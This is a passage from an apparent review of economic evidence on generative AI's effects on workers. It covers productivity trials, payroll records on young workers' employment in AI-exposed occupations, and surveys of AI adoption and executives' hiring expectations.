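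Similar doubts about measurement apply to office work. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) reports a before-and-after comparison of employees at several large international companies, with other employees as a control. Among people who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, actions such as creating content in Word rose by 21% and communication rose by 7%. The extra activity in Word may have made documents more useful or only longer.

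### Agents that handle whole tasks

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI agent that could handle a customer's whole enquiry. For 17 days in August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba had 302 customer service workers supervise the agent on standard enquiries while dealing with all other customers themselves. Another 345 workers handled every chat without it.

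Chats suitable for the agent became 17% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Across all chats the time saved was only 3%, because fewer than one in ten were suitable. The supervisors could pay more attention to their other customers, who gave them slightly higher ratings.

The AI agent finished 35% of its chats without help. These were 65% shorter than similar chats with a person, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, although they gave lower ratings. When the agent called in a worker because a customer had become frustrated, the chat took 41% longer than similar ones that people handled throughout, and ratings fell by 0.93 points. Workers also put less effort into these chats, perhaps because they thought the customer was already lost. An agent can therefore save time overall but leave workers with some of the most unpleasant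 conversations.

Trials of assistants that only suggest a reply or a line of code may not predict the effects of agents. A worker with an assistant still takes part in every task, so a trial mainly measures how much faster the worker gets. An agent can do some tasks without a worker and turn the rest of the job into supervision.

Many of the tools are also old. The customer support rollout took place mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and Alibaba's agent was more than two years old by late 2026, when the best models could complete far longer tasks. Newer agents could probably take on many more enquiries, but the trial can't show how many more, or whether customers would like them better. Researchers also can't easily repeat the older trials, because some programmers now refuse to work without AI and others run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure the time spent on any one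 task.

### Which workers gain most

Early studies suggested that AI helps weaker workers most and so narrows the gap between them and their colleagues. Later evidence from programming is less consistent.

| Study | Design | Gain for less experienced workers | Gain for more experienced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | Staggered rollout | About 30% | Little or none, with slightly lower quality |
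| Cui and colleagues, as reported by Walsh | Two randomised trials and a staggered rollout | 27% to 39% | 8% to 13% |
| He and colleagues, programming | Staggered rollout | 27% | 38% to 42%, not a statistically significant difference |

In customer support, the AI probably helped newcomers most because it had learned from the firm's best agents. Its suggestions taught newcomers methods that the best agents mostly knew already. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether firms should pay top workers for the knowledge that such systems take from them.

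AI can also help people do work they aren't trained for. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. On tasks beyond their training, AI raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points and didn't reduce their immediate understanding of the tasks. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues) reports a randomised trial with 573 consultants. They did better at data science with ChatGPT, though not as well as experts. When they later answered technical questions without it, they did no better than the control group. A tool that lets many more people do a job may not raise pay for that job, as with navigation apps for taxi drivers.

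AI can lower the quality of work and widen the differences between workers when they need skill to judge what it gives them. *Faster, Higher, Stronger* (Klier, 2026), a randomised trial with 128 employees of an industrial company, found that AI made people faster at all three tasks tested. When the task was to present or create material, AI improved quality and mostly helped weaker workers. When the task was to acquire knowledge, AI lowered quality and widened the differences in quality between workers.

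Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, across 30 million contributions to open-source projects, less experienced programmers used AI most but experienced ones got the productivity gains. This evidence comes from records of ordinary work, so it is weaker than a randomised trial. *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) points out that if novices use AI to submit more code of lower quality, experienced developers have to spend more time reviewing and fixing it. A study that measures each person's output separately could count the novice's gain without linking it to the experienced colleague's loss.

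### Why higher output doesn't settle jobs or pay

Employers may not hire more novices even where AI helps novices most. Suppose a trainee resolves two enquiries an hour and an experienced agent resolves three. If AI makes the trainee 30% faster and does nothing for the experienced agent, the trainee's output rises from 67% to 87% of the experienced agent's. The firm might then prefer trainees to experienced staff, but if it employs 130 trainees and has no more enquiries than before, it needs only 100 of them. It might also buy an AI system that handles simple enquiries and hire no trainees at all. Large gains for novices in trials are therefore compatible with the fall in young workers' employment that some payroll records show.

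Frank Nagle, a researcher quoted by MIT Sloan, calls replacing junior employees with AI a "profound strategic error" because firms need people who will become senior staff. He may be right about firms' long-term interests, but a firm that expects to hire trained workers from competitors has less reason to train its own.

AI's effect on the total number of jobs depends partly on how much more customers buy when prices fall, which these studies don't measure. The software company that He and colleagues studied did not cut its number of active programmers as output rose. Total pull requests grew about one and a half times as much as pull requests per active developer, which implies that the number of people writing code rose by roughly half. Some of the additional people may have been managers who had written little code before, and the company may have been growing for other reasons.

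Pay depends on the terms that employers set. Managers at the customer support firm estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay, usually for meeting targets such as chats per hour. Faster workers may have earned more at first, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, and a firm can raise its targets. Alibaba paid its workers by the chat, and during the trial it paid them for suitable enquiries whether they or the AI agent handled them. An employer that later stopped paying workers for the AI agent's chats could keep the whole saving.

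Many trials also end too soon to show any effect on hiring or wages. Alibaba made its agent available to all workers the day after the 17-day trial. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that the company had done the same with an earlier assistant after a four-week randomised trial among 5,940 new customer service staff. Once everyone has the tool, researchers can't compare workers with and without it over the following years. A longer trial inside one firm would still miss much of the effect on employment, because people the firm decides not to hire are in neither group.

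## Payroll and government records since 2022

Unlike experiments, payroll and government records can show whether hiring has fallen. These records show no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But they show that American employers have hired fewer young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and there are signs of something similar in Denmark, France and Ireland. Researchers disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

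### The ADP payroll data

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which handles payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month and overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and occupations exposed to AI. It also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, so employment in the sample has grown faster than in the country as a whole.

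The main measure of AI exposure comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks listed in official descriptions of each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model could halve the time it takes, and as half if that would also require software built around the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by their scores and divide them into quintiles. Software developers and customer service workers are highly exposed, while the least exposed quintile includes manual labourers, cleaners and many healthcare workers.

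Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the quintile most exposed to AI rose by about 4%. The difference might reflect a mild slowdown in exposed jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread displacement.

### How to read the 19% gap

The study's main finding is that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as their employment in less exposed occupations. Exposed occupations are those in the top two quintiles of AI exposure, which employed about 57% of the age group in November 2022. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 young workers.

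| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 570 | 507 | -11% |
| Three least exposed quintiles | 430 | 473 | +10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | -2% |

If the exposed group had grown by 10%, as the comparison group did, it would have had 627 workers. It had 507, which is 19% fewer. The 19% is therefore a shortfall against the comparison group, and the actual number of young workers in exposed jobs fell by 11%. The number of young workers overall fell by only 2%, though every older age group grew.

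The measure doesn't distinguish between young people who can't find work and young people who take a different kind of job. Suppose two occupations each employ 1,000 young people, and 100 who would have worked in the first go into the second instead. That leaves 900 in the first and 1,100 in the second, so the first is 18% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the second, even though nobody is out of work. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset about two-thirds of the fall in exposed ones. The data can't show how many of the people in those extra jobs would have preferred an exposed one.

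People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers sampled, so their shortfall in exposed occupations amounts to about 1% of all jobs in the sample. Older workers in these occupations have no comparable shortfall, although those aged 26 to 30 have done slightly worse than people their age in other occupations.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown four percentage points in less than a year. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that allowed for changes at each firm, so they can't be compared directly with the 19%.

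### Fewer hires

Employment in an occupation can fall because more people leave or because fewer people join. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a firm's payroll includes someone who wasn't on it the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and separations have fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Hiring has also fallen, and by more in exposed occupations, which accounts for the employment gap.

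An Irish government report similarly found, according to Gizmodo, that adjustment to AI had happened mainly through hiring and not through the displacement of existing workers. A possible exception comes from a study of unemployment insurance claims in California, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

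Reduced hiring is harder to see than layoffs. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer may take another job, stay in education or spend longer looking for work, and payroll data don't include people who have no job. People may struggle to enter an occupation even when its existing employees are quite safe.

### Where AI substitutes for workers

Occupations with the same exposure score can have opposite prospects, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies people's conversations with the AI model Claude. The researchers treat AI as substituting for labour when people hand a task over to it, and as complementing labour when people use it to learn, check or improve something.

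Young workers' employment has fallen in occupations where AI is commonly used to automate tasks. Each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation score is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30. The difference is close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use has no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but each standard deviation increase in it is associated with employment growth about 2 points higher for workers aged 41 to 49. More recent data on how people use Claude give broadly the same results.

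This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is responsible, because a general slump in office work wouldn't obviously depend on how people use Claude. But handing a task to Claude doesn't show that an employer needs fewer people. The user may spend the time saved on other work, and Claude's users may not be representative of the occupation as a whole.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, which newcomers have less of. Young workers' employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation. It may therefore only reflect a weaker market for graduates.

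Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) present all six findings in *No Widespread Displacement* as descriptive, not causal: no widespread job loss, the gap for young workers, its growth, the fall in hiring, the link with automation and the stability of base pay. When they ask whether AI is behind the changes, they write, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

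Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to less exposed ones before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare young workers in the most and least exposed quintiles, using firms with records back to 2018. During the pandemic, employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, bringing the two groups back near their earlier relative positions by November 2022. The other 17 have taken the most exposed quintile well below its earlier position. A correction of pandemic hiring can therefore explain much of the decline before ChatGPT, but it would not by itself explain why the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

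Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that higher interest rates are a more likely cause than AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in the answer, but others can check their evidence. In about 238 million American job advertisements, vacancies in the quintile most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and fell sharply during the rest of that year, before ChatGPT could have affected hiring.

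The early decline also seems too quick for AI to have caused it. In the 2025 version of the Canaries study, almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software only in March 2023, and it launched a business version of ChatGPT that August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

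Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that the 22 to 25 age group shrinks automatically when hiring slows. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65 and neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the youngest group falls from 400 people to 300. Older groups lose some members to the next age group but gain as many from the one below. A hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages would therefore look like a 25% cut in jobs for young workers. Advertisements for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations did fall roughly in parallel.

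Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation with a measure of how strongly employment in each occupation reacted to past rate changes. Controlling for this sensitivity barely changes their results, partly because some of the most sensitive occupations, such as construction jobs, have little exposure to AI. The measure is based on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt software or finance. However, the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and started to fall.

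Government records suggest that interest rates explain less than half of the decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses US records that link workers to employers to compare industries within each state. In the fifth of state-industry groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

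The ageing effect can't explain the whole gap either, because young workers in less exposed occupations grow older too. The effect would be larger in exposed occupations if people entered them later, after college, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. Still, the ageing effect means that anything that reduced hiring in exposed occupations, including higher interest rates, would hit the youngest age group hardest, so the concentration of losses among the young doesn't distinguish AI from other causes.

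Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to attribute to AI because few firms could have reorganised their work that quickly. Some may have delayed hiring, though, because they expected AI to improve. The gap kept widening in 2025 and 2026, when AI was more capable and more widely used, which fits an AI explanation better than the initial drop does.

Hiring has also been weak across the American economy. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, and it hurts first-time job seekers most. According to Higher Ed Dive, the economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens attribute roughly a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for the skills that AI jobs require. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* treats the low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties and finds no large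 AI-related job losses in high-tech industries.

### Education, remote work and national surveys

Education weakens the Canaries results more than any other factor the researchers tested. The table shows the change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile, relative to those in the least exposed. Because the figures compare these two quintiles, they are not alternative estimates of the 19%.

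| What the estimate allows for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | -17.9 points | -19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | -17.8 | -17.4 |
| Remote work | -15.2 | -18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | -9.1 | -5.9 (not significant) |
| All three | -8.0 (not significant) | -5.1 (not significant) |

Which estimate is best depends on why education matters. If the market for graduates has weakened for other reasons, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their education, the smaller estimates are better. If AI is good at the work that graduates learn to do at college, then allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger estimates are better. These explanations can't be separated using these data, because occupations that employ many graduates also tend to be highly exposed. But even among occupations where fewer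 than 30% of workers have a degree, employment has grown in the least exposed jobs and fallen in the most exposed.

The evidence on remote work also conflicts. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work, which may make it harder to train new staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records and got the opposite result. The two datasets cover different workers, and Lambert and Schindler define "junior" by the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it by age.

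Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the quintile most exposed to AI fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed in the ADP sample, but by about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey estimate's margin of error runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1. The Census Bureau revised its population estimates during this period, and counting respondents instead, which avoids the effect of the revision, gives a fall of nearly 5 points.

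The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 points in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the ADP sample has a gap of 7 points but the survey shows exposed jobs growing 25 points faster than the least exposed. This sector employs 24% of young workers in the survey but only 16% in the ADP sample. Some young people may have found office jobs in hospitals, schools and government that the ADP figures largely miss. The 19% gap is more credible for young workers in white-collar industries than for all young Americans.

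The results are also less certain when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of the firm's overall performance. In the 2025 version of the study, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed quintile was roughly 12%. With the same method and updated data, it is about 5% and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed quintile has held up at around 12%.

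### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Researchers who compare occupations attribute to AI anything else that happens to the exposed ones. Comparing firms that have adopted AI with similar firms that haven't avoids much of this problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't do this because ADP removes firms' identities from its data. As the nearest substitute, they group American states by how much people there use Claude. In the states with the most use, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 19%, more than in any other group of states.

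*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, software development and teaching. It linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, then compared how outcomes changed after November 2022 for workers who had adopted AI chatbots and for those who had not.

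In Denmark, as in the United States, early-career employment has fallen in several exposed occupations, but it has fallen no further at workplaces that encourage staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces. The workplaces that encourage chatbots have kept the same mix of young and older staff as the others, and the same total hours to within 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect on employment even where employers also provide training and a company chatbot.

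Their estimates are precise enough to limit how much of the fall in early-career workers' share of employment AI adoption could explain. That share fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. At workplaces that encourage chatbot use, about 43% of the total, the largest fall consistent with the data is 0.33 points. Across all workplaces, AI adoption could therefore explain at most about 0.14 points (43% of 0.33), or less than a quarter of the decline.

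This is the strongest evidence against attributing the early decline to AI, but the records end in December 2024, when most workers used chatbots that answered questions rather than agents that could finish long tasks. The American gap has widened considerably since then.

The second is that AI can affect firms that don't use it. If a retailer starts writing its advertisements with ChatGPT, its former marketing agency may stop hiring, whether or not the agency uses AI. Firms may also postpone hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. In either case, firms that use AI and firms that don't could both employ fewer young people, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the decline.

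Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept" and argue that it is small. The 11 occupations' share of total hours and earnings in Denmark has been stable at 20%, and 99.5% of workers who don't use chatbots report no effect on their pay. However, the survey covered only people who had jobs in these occupations, so it leaves out those who failed to get one.

By contrast, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger find that fewer people have entered junior positions at US firms that adopt AI, in line with what Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. Their firm-level study, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), uses résumés and job advertisements, and counts a firm as an adopter if its advertisements ask for generative AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard question whether that captures the use of ordinary chatbots, which need no specialist staff.

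The two measures may identify different kinds of firms. A firm that recruits AI specialists is probably changing its work more deeply than one that only encourages chatbot use, so it may have more reason to cut junior hiring. It is also more likely to be a technology company that hired too many people during the pandemic. Neither study assigned AI to firms at random, so the apparent effects of AI in both could come from other differences between the firms.

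### France, Canada and the missing white-collar jobs

French evidence resembles the American pattern. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (French Treasury, 2026) also notes an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, but cautions that existing studies can't determine AI's total effect because too little time has passed and few firms make much use of it.

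Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians has also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The simplest explanation is a general slowdown, though that could hide a smaller effect of AI in particular occupations.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a much larger estimate, from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause.

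If white-collar employment was on its old trend in April 2023, about 800,000 of the estimated 1.5 million missing jobs are ones that employers never created, rather than jobs that people lost. The estimate also depends on assuming that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its earlier rate. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (February 2026) listed several reasons for falling employment in white-collar industries, including the correction of pandemic overhiring, efforts to streamline operations, and automation, only part of which involves AI.

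White-collar job losses are compatible with the 4% growth of highly exposed occupations in the ADP sample because the two measures cover different sets of jobs. The ADP figure also includes only firms that survived throughout the period, so it is better suited to comparing groups of workers than to estimating national job growth.

| Source | What it compares | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
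| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Occupations, by workers' age | Other causes that affect exposed occupations; jobs at new or small firms |
| Tucker | Industries within states, by workers' age | Differences between occupations in the same industry |
| Banque de France | Occupations | Other causes that affect exposed occupations |
| Statistics Canada | Occupations | Effects limited to a few occupations |
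| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers and workplaces with and without chatbots | Effects on firms that don't use AI; changes after 2024 |
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger | Firms that do and don't advertise for AI skills | Firms that use AI without advertising for it; other differences between firms |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | Employment now and its trend before the pandemic | Any other reason for the trend to change |

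### Pay

In the ADP data, inflation-adjusted base pay has changed little with AI exposure, for both young and older workers. Average pay can hide changes, because if firms hire fewer newcomers, the remaining workers are more experienced and better paid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also looked at people who stayed with the same firm. Their pay has grown somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference is small and appears at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits has no obvious relationship with exposure.

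The ADP figures cover only base pay, so employers could have cut bonuses, commissions, overtime and company shares without affecting them. These forms of pay matter most in some of the well-paid occupations that are highly exposed to AI. Tucker uses government earnings records and finds that early-career workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries than in others.

Danish workers who use chatbots earn 4% to 9% more than similar colleagues who don't, but Humlum and Vestergaard show that this gap existed before ChatGPT. Since then the average earnings of the two groups have moved together, and the researchers rule out an effect of more than 2% in either direction. That holds even for people who use chatbots every day or report saving more than an hour a day. It also holds for teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements, and for software developers, who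 negotiate individually.

Some chatbot users may have benefited by changing occupation. Users have been more likely than non-users to switch since 2022, and earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed Danes. The effect is too small to raise users' average pay, and people may have tried chatbots because they changed jobs, rather than changing jobs because they used chatbots.

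*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, makes the clearest claim that pay is falling. It compares 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude to identify which are exposed to AI. It reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The decline is 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% for service workers, with no significant effect for top earners.

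Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That would be 6.7% of a salary of about $72,000, so the "decline in wage growth" probably means wages are 6.7% lower than they would otherwise have been. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

That conclusion needs support from other data. The study compares occupations, so any other change in exposed occupations' pay after 2023 would appear as an effect of AI. A 24% effect on service workers' pay within about two years is also surprisingly large, given no sign of an effect on their employment. The ADP figures show much smaller differences in pay, and the Danish records show none among chatbot users, though those records end a year earlier.

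Small average effects on pay may average out gains in some occupations and losses in others, as Autor and Thompson's expertise model would predict. Employers also rarely cut the pay of existing staff and may find it easier to stop recruiting, so pay might change later than hiring.

### Evidence that AI harms some workers

The case for a slowdown starts from the premise that AI harms some workers. The records make this plausible for people in their early twenties who want white-collar work. Young workers' employment has fallen most where AI can take over tasks, the gap has kept growing for more than three years, and government records show a similar decline. But given the Danish results and the sensitivity to education, AI may have caused only a small part of the decline. AI has probably reduced hiring for some young people, more so since 2024 than before, but nobody has reliably measured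 by how much.

The same records are strong evidence that AI had not put large numbers of people out of work by mid-2026. Even if AI caused the entire gap among young workers in the ADP sample, the shortfall would be about 1% of the sample's jobs, and some of the people affected have probably found other work. The Burning Glass estimate allows for a larger effect, but only if AI is the main reason white-collar employment departed from its earlier trend.

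A study that followed firms' use of AI agents and their hiring through 2026 would be more informative than another comparison between occupations. It would need to include the firms' suppliers and competitors, as well as young people who never appear on a payroll.

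## AI use at work, and what employers and workers report

Payroll records show who has a job, but rarely whether the employer uses AI. Surveys can measure AI use, but the results depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they count as use. In 2026, about a fifth of American firms say they use AI, and about half of American employees say they use it at work, mostly for a small part of the week. Executives report that AI has had almost no effect so far on how many people they employ, but they expect some reductions by 2028.

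### How many firms and workers use AI

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Six months earlier, 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% every day (Gallup, 2026). Daily use is 44% in technology, 29% in finance and between 8% and 17% in most other industries.

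The rates for firms are much lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed (2026), citing a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the rate at just over 21% for the second quarter. The Census Bureau also calculates a rate weighted by employment, which *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts at 32%. Rates differ even more across the three surveys that Allen (2026) compares in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*: the Census survey, a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, and a household survey.

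| Survey | Date | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Second quarter of 2026 | Firms that use AI | 21% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | Share of employment at firms that use AI | 32% |
| Household survey | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 53% |
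| Atlanta Fed | November 2025 | Share of employment at firms that use language models | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed | November 2025 | Share of employment at firms that use any AI | 78% |

Part of the difference comes from counting firms rather than people. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and they are the most likely to use AI. Suppose 40% of these firms and 18% of smaller ones use AI. Then about 18% of all firms use AI, but about 30% of employees work for a firm that uses it.

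Allen thinks these sampling differences are the main reason the surveys disagree. But weighting the Census results by employment raises the rate only from 18% to 32%, far short of 78%, so other differences must also matter a lot. The Atlanta Fed counts robots, driverless vehicles and machine learning for data processing as AI. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI that firms used to produce goods or services. It now asks about any business function, but firms may still take the question to mean substantial use. About a tenth of its respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI, and senior executives may feel pressure to say that theirs does.

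A firm-level rate is also a poor measure of how many people use AI. If ten people at a company of 1,000 use it, all 1,000 count towards the share of employment at firms with AI. The amount of use is more informative about the effect on workers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, along with about 3,000 American employees. The employees used generative AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week and the executives used AI for 1.5 hours, or roughly 4% of a 40-hour week. But time spent is becoming less informative, because a person can now give an agent instructions in ten minutes and leave it to work for hours.

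### The tasks AI could do and the tasks people use it for

AI could speed up far more work than people currently use it for. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) measured this gap in a study for Anthropic. They started with a database of tasks in about 800 American occupations and Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which ones a language model could do in half the time. They then checked which of these tasks people use Claude for at work.

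Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered if a language model could speed it up and they see enough work-related use of Claude for it. A covered task gets full weight if people hand it over to Claude and half weight if they work on it with Claude. For each occupation, they average the results, weighted by the time workers spend on each task, and call the score "observed exposure". Suppose clerks spend half the week on data entry, which people hand over to Claude, a fifth on letters, which people write with its help, and the rest on tasks for which nobody uses it. The occupation's score is 50% plus 10%, or 60%.

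In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry clerks are at 67%. About 30% of workers are in occupations with zero observed exposure, such as cooks, motorcycle mechanics and bartenders.

Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that people don't use AI for some tasks because models still can't do them well enough, and for others because of legal limits, specialised software or the need for human checks. A language model could speed up authorising drug refills, for example, but they found nobody using Claude for it.

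The gap is hard to measure exactly. The score makes it look larger than it is, because it leaves out ChatGPT and every other competitor to Claude, and because an occupation would score only 50% even if people used Claude for every task but always worked alongside it. But the ratings of what AI could do make the gap look smaller than it is, because they date from early 2023 and models have become far more capable since then.

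Anthropic (2026) later asked Claude users how much of their work AI could do on its own, and linked about 9,700 of them to records of how they used Claude. Their estimates were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations but lower than the theoretical ratings. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years' experience estimated that AI could currently do a smaller share of their work than people in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points, often because they thought it lacked judgment and knowledge of the situation.

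About 30% of these users have computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% are women, so they are not typical workers. Still, both the usage records and the survey suggest that employers could use AI much more even if laboratories released no better models.

### What executives say about headcount

More than 90% of the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not changed employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, executives reported that AI had reduced employment by 0.09% in the United States and 0.14% in the United Kingdom, and had increased it slightly in Germany and Australia. Central banks ran the American, British and German surveys, which helped to attract senior executives who might ignore a commercial questionnaire.

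The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. About a quarter thought AI would reduce employment at their firms, and 63% expected no effect. The average forecast was a fall of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a fall of 1.2%. British executives expected a fall of 1.4%, up from 0.8% when the Bank of England asked in early 2025. In a smaller British sample, executives who expected to reduce employment thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. That fits the payroll records, in which hiring has changed more than layoffs.

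American employees expected the opposite, that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives make hiring decisions, so their answers are probably a better guide to firms' plans, but they may be wrong about what AI will be able to do. Their past forecasts of their firms' employment a year ahead have been fairly accurate, but those forecasts mostly concerned ordinary business changes. The surveys also ended in January 2026, before most of that year's progress in AI.

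The averages can hide drastic cuts at a few firms. Executives chose from five bands, and Yotzov and colleagues treated every expected cut of more than 5% as a cut of 7.5%. A firm that planned to halve its staff would count the same as one that planned to lose 6%. The forecasts also exclude jobs at new firms and any hiring that results when AI lowers prices and customers spend the savings elsewhere.

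### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

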